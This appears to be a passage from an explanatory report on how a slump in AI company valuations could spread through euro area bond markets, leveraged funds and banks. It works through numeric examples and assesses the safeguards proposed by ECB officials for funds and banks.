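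An AI slump would at first put these pension funds in the opposite position. If yields fell, their bonds would gain value and their lenders would have to return cash to them. They would be in trouble only if something else pushed yields up. The British case is good evidence that leverage can turn a rise in yields into a crash within days, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI slump would cause that rise.

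### When rising yields bring AI valuations down

Losses could also spread in the other direction, from government bonds to AI shares. Vamvakidis and Wu warned that higher yields could lower the valuations of AI-related assets by raising discount rates, the returns investors require.

Shares have a duration too. With steady growth, the formula from the section on share prices gives:

duration of a share ≈ 1 / (required return − growth)

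The fast-growing company in that section had a required return of 8% and expected growth of 6%, so its duration is 50. The slow-growing one, with expected growth of 2%, has a duration of about 17. If yields rise by 0.1 percentage points and nothing else changes, the fast-growing company's share price falls by about 5%, while the price of a bond with a duration of 8 falls by 0.8%. A rise in yields that lowers government bond prices modestly could therefore lower AI share prices much more.

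However, the effect on AI shares depends heavily on why yields rise. Vamvakidis and Wu attributed the rise in yields to energy prices, concerns about public finances and, in some countries, stronger growth than expected. When faster growth pushes yields up, AI companies may also earn more, so their shares need not fall. Nothing offsets the higher discount rate when yields rise because investors distrust governments or fear inflation. AI shares held up as yields rose in the summer of 2026, so higher yields clearly do not always bring them down.

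Vamvakidis and Wu also pointed out that higher yields reduce the value of bonds that investors have pledged as collateral. Suppose an investor has pledged €100 of government bonds for a €95 loan and used the money to buy AI shares. If the bonds have a duration of 8 and yields rise by half a percentage point, the bonds' value falls to €96. A lender that still lends only 95% of the bonds' value will now provide €91.20, so the investor must find €3.80. Selling AI shares is an obvious way to raise the money, even if the news about AI is good.

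Funds that lose money on those shares may then sell government bonds, which would push yields up again. Lower expected interest rates can interrupt this loop when a slump starts with bad news about AI. They are much less likely to interrupt it when the slump starts with inflation or doubts about public debt, because rising yields are then driving the fall in shares. A saver who owns government bonds as protection against an AI crash is therefore most exposed if the crash begins in the bond market.

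## Banks' links to exposed investors, and the safeguards the ECB wants

Euro area banks have lent fairly little to AI companies. By June 2026 they had agreed to lend €24.3 billion to 165 important companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). The companies had borrowed about €13 billion of this and could still draw about €11 billion.

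Companies tend to use their credit lines when other lenders turn them away, so the full €24.3 billion better reflects what banks could have at stake in a slump. Losing half of it, about €12 billion, would wipe out less than 1% of the roughly €1.4 trillion of core capital (mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first) at the large banks the ECB supervises.

The count leaves out some loans that banks book outside the euro area. It may also miss loans to data-centre vehicles that no technology company controls, such as Hyperion, of which Meta owns only 20%. But even if the true figure were three times as high, the same rate of loss would cost banks less than 3% of their core capital. The ECB therefore has good reason to think banks' direct exposure is not material. It is concerned instead about what banks could lose through non-banks.

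Non-banks hold more than half of the euro area financial sector's assets, according to Eurofi's *Enhancing the NBFI resilience* (2025). About a fifth of banks have 95% of the links between banks and non-banks, according to AUB's *Banks remain the central pillar of the euro area*, which summarises the views of Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's Executive Board. Losses that reached banks through these links would therefore fall mainly on that fifth.

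### Loans, repo and derivatives

Banks give funds credit lines, which can prevent forced sales. A fund that borrows €10 to repay departing investors doesn't have to sell €10 of bonds that day. But the bank now has a larger loan to a fund that is losing money and investors. If the bank cancels the line to protect itself, the fund has to sell.

In repo, the haircut (the gap between a bond's value and the loan against it) protects the bank. If a fund borrows €98 against €100 of bonds and then fails, and the bank can sell the bonds for only €95, the bank loses €3. With a 5% haircut, it would have lent €95 and lost nothing.

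In derivatives, the same protection comes from margin, which is cash or securities that one side gives the other in case of a failure to pay. Initial margin covers possible future losses, and variation margin covers losses that have already happened. Suppose a fund makes a €100 bet on AI shares through a bank and provides €10 of initial margin. If the shares fall by 4%, the fund owes the bank €4 of variation margin. If the fund can't pay and the shares have fallen by 20% in total by the time the bank closes the bet, the initial margin covers €10 of the €20 loss and the bank bears the other €10.

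Something like this happened in March 2021 to the banks that dealt with Archegos, an American firm that managed one family's fortune. Archegos had used derivatives to make very large bets on a few shares through several banks, none of which knew the size of its bets with the others. When the shares fell, Archegos couldn't provide the margin it owed, and the banks rushed to sell. They lost more than $10 billion in total, including around $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse, which had accepted initial margin of only about 7.5% on many of the bets.

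The collapse of Archegos is strong evidence that a fall in a handful of shares can badly hurt a bank that owns hardly any of them for its own account, but weaker evidence of a threat to the whole financial system, because the wider stock market barely reacted. AI shares make up far more of the market than the shares Archegos bet on did, so many funds could miss their margin payments at once.

### Deposits

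Investment funds, insurers and pension funds keep spare cash in bank deposits or lend it to banks for short periods. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2025*, de Guindos warned that banks' growing links with non-banks could expose weaknesses in bank funding when markets are under stress. A special feature in that Review examined the systemic risk from these links.

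When a fund repays a saver, the money usually moves from the fund's account at one bank to the saver's account at another. The deposit stays in the banking system, but the fund's bank has to replace that funding. It may have to pay more to do so, or sell bonds when other sellers are already pushing prices down.

Bank regulation already treats much of this money as unreliable. Under the main liquidity rule, banks must hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress. They must assume that most deposits from financial firms will leave within that time, unless the firms need them for services such as payments. A bank with €10 billion of such deposits needs about €10 billion of liquid assets to cover them. The rule helps less if funds stop buying a bank's longer-term bonds, because the bank might struggle to replace that money for months.

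### Credit protection that banks buy from investors

*Bank reliance on credit protection providers via synthetic risk transfers* (Storz, 2026), Box 6 of the November Review, covers a less familiar link. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps a group of loans but pays investors to bear some of the losses on them. *ECB warns of growing risks from €630bn synthetic credit transfer market* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that non-bank investors protect about €630 billion of euro area banks' loans in this way.

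The €630 billion is the value of the loans, and investors normally agree to cover only a small part of it. For example, a bank might need €7 of capital for €100 of company loans. If investors promise to cover the first €8 of losses, regulators require only €1.50 of capital for what remains. The bank can use the freed €5.50 of capital to make more loans.

The bank depends on investors to renew the deal when it ends. If they have lost money on AI and refuse, the bank must again find €5.50 of capital or lend less. On these invented terms, replacing all the protection would take about €35 billion, or 2.5% of the large banks' core capital. Deals usually last several years. If a quarter ended each year and none were renewed, banks would need about €9 billion a year, which they could probably cover from profits. A few banks that use these deals heavily could find this much harder.

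The risk can also return to the banks when they lend to the investors. A fund might borrow €4 from another bank to provide the €8 of protection. If the protected loans then lose €6, the fund has €2 left and owes €4, so the second bank loses €2. Supervisors looking only at the first bank would think that the risk had left the banking system.

Protection may also make a bank less careful about choosing and monitoring borrowers. Investors have good reason to guard against this because they bear the first losses, but they usually know less about the borrowers than the bank does. An ECB working paper from March 2026 studied how these deals affect the riskiness of banks' loans, banks' monitoring and their links with investors, according to IACPM's *Synthetic, but how much risk transfer?* (2026).

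### What the banks' figures cover

In mid-2025 the large banks that the ECB supervises had core capital equal to about 16% of their risk-weighted assets, while supervisors expected about 11%. Risk-weighting makes safe assets count for less, so a bank needs less capital for a mortgage than for a loan to a young company. The banks held nearly 160% of the liquid assets required by the 30-day rule and earned about 10% a year on shareholders' money. The foreword to the November review called banks "strongly positioned to absorb shocks", and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) described liquidity ratios and capital buffers as stable.

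The banks also did well in the 2025 stress test. In its scenario, trade conflict and geopolitical tension caused a three-year slump, which cut the average core capital ratio of 96 euro area banks by four percentage points to 12%. An AI crash would have to be very severe to cause losses that large.

However, the stress test mainly measured whether banks could survive bad loans and falling asset prices, under the assumption that they would keep the same loans and other assets throughout. It did not include a loop that could occur in a real crisis, in which banks cut credit to funds, the funds sell bonds, and lower bond prices then hurt the banks.

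Averages are also misleading when the links are so concentrated. A $5.5 billion loss would hardly change the capital ratio of the banking system, but it would lower the ratio of a bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets by almost three percentage points, possibly within a few days. The figures are good evidence that euro area banks as a group would survive an AI crash, but they don't rule out serious trouble at one or two of the banks most closely linked to hedge funds.

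### Which step each safeguard would interrupt

Vujčić proposed safeguards for investment, money market and hedge funds in his speech on 16 November, Morningstar reported. The November Review added that banks should keep their capital buffers.

| Safeguard | Step it would interrupt | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal terms that fit a fund's assets | Withdrawals force a fund to sell quickly | Partly in EU law |
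| Larger and more usable buffers in money market funds | Money market funds stop lending to banks and companies | Minimum buffers in force; stronger ones only a proposal |
| Leverage limits for hedge funds | A small loss forces large sales | National authorities have the power to set them |
| Minimum margins or haircuts | Funds borrow heavily in good times, and lenders demand more security in bad ones | Proposal for hedge funds |
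| Bank capital buffers kept in place | Banks with losses cut lending | In force, with dated increases in some countries |

The ECB can't pass most of these measures itself. The European Commission has to propose new EU laws, and the European Parliament and national governments have to approve them. The Commission consulted on rules for non-banks in 2024. Its concerns included a lack of consistency and coordination in supervision, according to remarks republished by IEU Monitoring. De Guindos asked for a stronger framework in November 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025), and Vujčić was still asking for one a year later.

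### Withdrawal terms and money market funds

The fund in the earlier example had to sell €14.60 of securities immediately to meet large withdrawals. If its investors had to give a month's notice, the fund could sell about €0.70 a day for around 20 trading days. This would push prices down less and give other investors time to decide whether the bonds had become cheap.

EU law already requires managers of hedge funds and other alternative funds to make withdrawal terms consistent with how easily they can sell the fund's assets. Under rules that took effect in April 2026, managers of most funds with regular withdrawals must choose at least two tools from a list that includes notice periods, fees and limits on withdrawals. But managers decide when to use most of these tools, and a manager who fears losing customers may wait too long.

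Money market funds lend for short periods to governments, banks and companies, and their investors treat them almost like bank accounts. When other funds need cash, they often withdraw it from a money market fund. A money market fund that runs short of cash as a result may stop buying the short-term debt that banks use to fund themselves.

Vujčić wants these funds to have buffers that are "more usable in times of stress". A fund's manager may be reluctant to use even a large buffer. Some European money market funds must consider fees or limits on withdrawals if the assets they can turn into cash within a week fall below 30% of the total and investors withdraw more than 10% in a day. Suppose such a fund has €100, of which €32 is available within a week. Paying out €3 of that €32 would take the share below 30%, so the manager may sell other assets instead. Investors can also see the fund approaching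 the threshold, which gives them a reason to withdraw before it gets there.

American funds had a similar rule in March 2020. Lei Li, Yi Li and colleagues found that withdrawals sped up as the funds' liquid assets approached the threshold. US regulators removed the link in 2023 and required larger buffers. The funds' experience supports Vujčić's emphasis on usability, because a larger buffer doesn't help much if funds are afraid to use it.

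### Leverage limits, margins and haircuts

The lowest haircut that lenders accept sets a ceiling on a hedge fund's leverage:

maximum assets = own money / haircut

The table shows a fund with €2 of its own money when the price of its bonds falls by 1%.

| | 2% haircut | 5% haircut |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds before the fall | €100 | €40 |
| Own money after the fall | €1 | €1.60 |
| Bonds it can still hold | €50 | €32 |
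| Bonds it has to sell | €49 | €7.60 |

The higher haircut reduces forced sales by more than four-fifths, but the fund also buys €60 less of government bonds to begin with. Other investors have to buy those bonds, and they may want a higher yield. Governments would then pay a little more to borrow in normal times, in exchange for a lower risk of a sudden jump in borrowing costs.

Higher haircuts and margins can also cause the sales they are meant to prevent. If the fund holds €100 of bonds and lenders suddenly raise the haircut from 2% to 5%, it has to sell €60 of them even if prices haven't moved. A minimum introduced before a crisis would give funds time to adjust gradually, and lenders already applying a 5% haircut would have less reason to raise it in a panic. This is a good argument for a permanent minimum, but introducing one after AI shares had begun to fall could itself force funds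 to sell.

Rules on European funds also don't reach American lenders or hedge funds based elsewhere. A minimum haircut partly solves this because it can apply to the bank that provides the loan. A hedge fund in the Cayman Islands that borrows from a Frankfurt bank would face the same minimum as a European fund, but it could borrow from a bank in New York instead. This is why the ECB wanted measures aimed at activities as well as institutions, better sharing of data across borders, and prompt adoption of international reforms.

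The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, has set minimum haircuts for some lending to non-banks, but it exempted loans secured on government bonds. Those loans finance the hedge fund trades the ECB worries about, so the exemption leaves a large gap in international standards.

Leverage limits on the funds themselves have worked in a narrower area. After the 2022 crisis in the UK government bond market, Ireland and Luxembourg required funds that made leveraged bets on those bonds for pension schemes to hold enough spare assets to survive a three-percentage-point rise in yields. They could do this because the funds were based there. Many of the hedge funds that trade euro area government bonds are based elsewhere, so minimum haircuts look more promising for them than leverage limits.

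The ECB can also act more directly through its supervision of the euro area's largest banks. It can press them to find out how much a hedge fund has borrowed elsewhere and to demand enough margin. This requires no new law and would have addressed much of what went wrong with Archegos.

### Bank capital buffers

Authorities can release some capital buffers in a crisis, which lets banks absorb losses without cutting lending. Suppose a bank has €12 billion of capital for €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and must keep a ratio of 12%. If it loses €1 billion, it has to raise new capital or shrink those assets by more than €8 billion. If the authorities lower the requirement to 11%, the bank can keep lending to companies like the Stuttgart machine-tool maker.

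Banks are reluctant to use a buffer that authorities haven't released. Cyril Couaillier and colleagues found that during the pandemic, euro area banks close to their buffer requirements lent less to companies than other banks. Releasing the buffer reduces this problem, but authorities can only release a buffer they built up earlier.

All countries in the EU's banking union now have some form of releasable buffer, EconoTimes reported. Cyprus will introduce a 1% systemic-risk buffer on 31 December 2026. Lithuania will raise its countercyclical buffer, which authorities increase in good times and release in bad ones, from 1% to 1.25% in August 2027, and Croatia will raise its countercyclical buffer from 2% to 2.25% in October 2027. These measures have the firmest dates of any of the safeguards, but the increases are modest and the three countries have small banking systems.

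On 2 December Vujčić said EU law should firmly establish the principle of building these buffers early, according to Borsa Italiana's *Bce*. The November Review said current requirements were not holding back lending, although bankers often argue that higher ones reduce it. This is a good reason to keep the existing buffers, but weaker evidence about the effect of much larger ones. Buffers also act late in the chain, since they can limit the damage to borrowers but can't stop a fund from selling.

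### Whether the ECB should lend to non-banks

The ECB normally lends only to banks. Business Recorder's *ECB warns about financial risk coming from shadow banks* noted that non-banks are more vulnerable when markets move sharply because they lack access to central bank cash. Bentzien (2026), in *Vujcic*, reported that Vujčić said on 18 November that opening the ECB's balance sheet to non-banks might come up for discussion again, and connected the remark with hedge funds' growing importance. Vujčić was not making a proposal, and there is no timetable for such a change.

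Such lending could help, for example, a pension fund that has plenty of assets but needs cash at once. Suppose the fund owns government bonds worth €100 that would fetch only €90 in a panic. The central bank could lend it €85 against them, and the fund could repay the loan once markets calmed. The fund would not have to sell the bonds, and the central bank would lose money only if the fund failed and the bonds fetched less than €85. Lending would also conflict less with fighting inflation than buying bonds does, because the loan ends by itself.

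In theory, banks could borrow cash from the ECB and lend it to the fund. But they may refuse in a crisis, when they want to protect themselves and may not know which funds are sound.

Funds could take more risk if they expected help from the central bank. Suppose a fund keeps €10 of every €100 in cash that earns 2%, when bonds would pay 4%. Holding the cash costs the fund €0.20 a year per €100. A manager who can rely on the central bank has little reason to pay that, and competitors that keep no cash will show better returns. More funds would then need help in the next crisis.

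The Bank of England has tried to limit this problem. Since January 2025, insurers, pension funds and certain pension-related funds have been able to sign up for a facility that lends against UK government bonds when that market is severely disrupted. The Bank decides when to open it, and hedge funds can't use it.

That restriction shows the main difficulty with extending such loans to hedge funds. A leveraged hedge fund has already pledged most of its bonds to its repo lenders. The central bank could replace those lenders if they withdrew, but a fund that had lost all its own money on AI shares would still have to close its positions, because a loan would not restore that money. Lending to well-capitalised pension funds and insurers is therefore easier to justify, though hedge funds are more likely to start the sales.

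### The conflict with more market-based finance

Vujčić wants European companies to raise more money from markets, and some of these safeguards would make that harder. If a corporate bond fund had to keep 10% of its assets in cash instead of 5%, it would have €5 less to lend to companies for every €100 invested. Longer notice periods might also drive savers back to bank deposits.

He replies that a larger role for non-banks "must go hand in hand with stronger systemwide safeguards". A company gains little from borrowing cheaply in the bond market for five years if it cannot refinance when its debt falls due in the sixth. The argument is convincing for funds that own rarely traded bonds or loans, where a rush to sell does the most damage. It is much weaker for funds that own shares in large listed companies, because those funds can usually repay investors quickly.

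The drawbacks of stricter rules also depend on which kind of market finance Europe wants. Morningstar reported that policymakers see a shortage of investment in risky new businesses as a key reason why Europe lags behind the United States and China in new technology. Those businesses need investors who buy shares and can wait for years, and stricter rules on hedge funds' repo borrowing would hardly affect such investors. Tighter withdrawal terms could even help, because a fund can more safely hold assets that take a long time to sell if its investors can't leave overnight.
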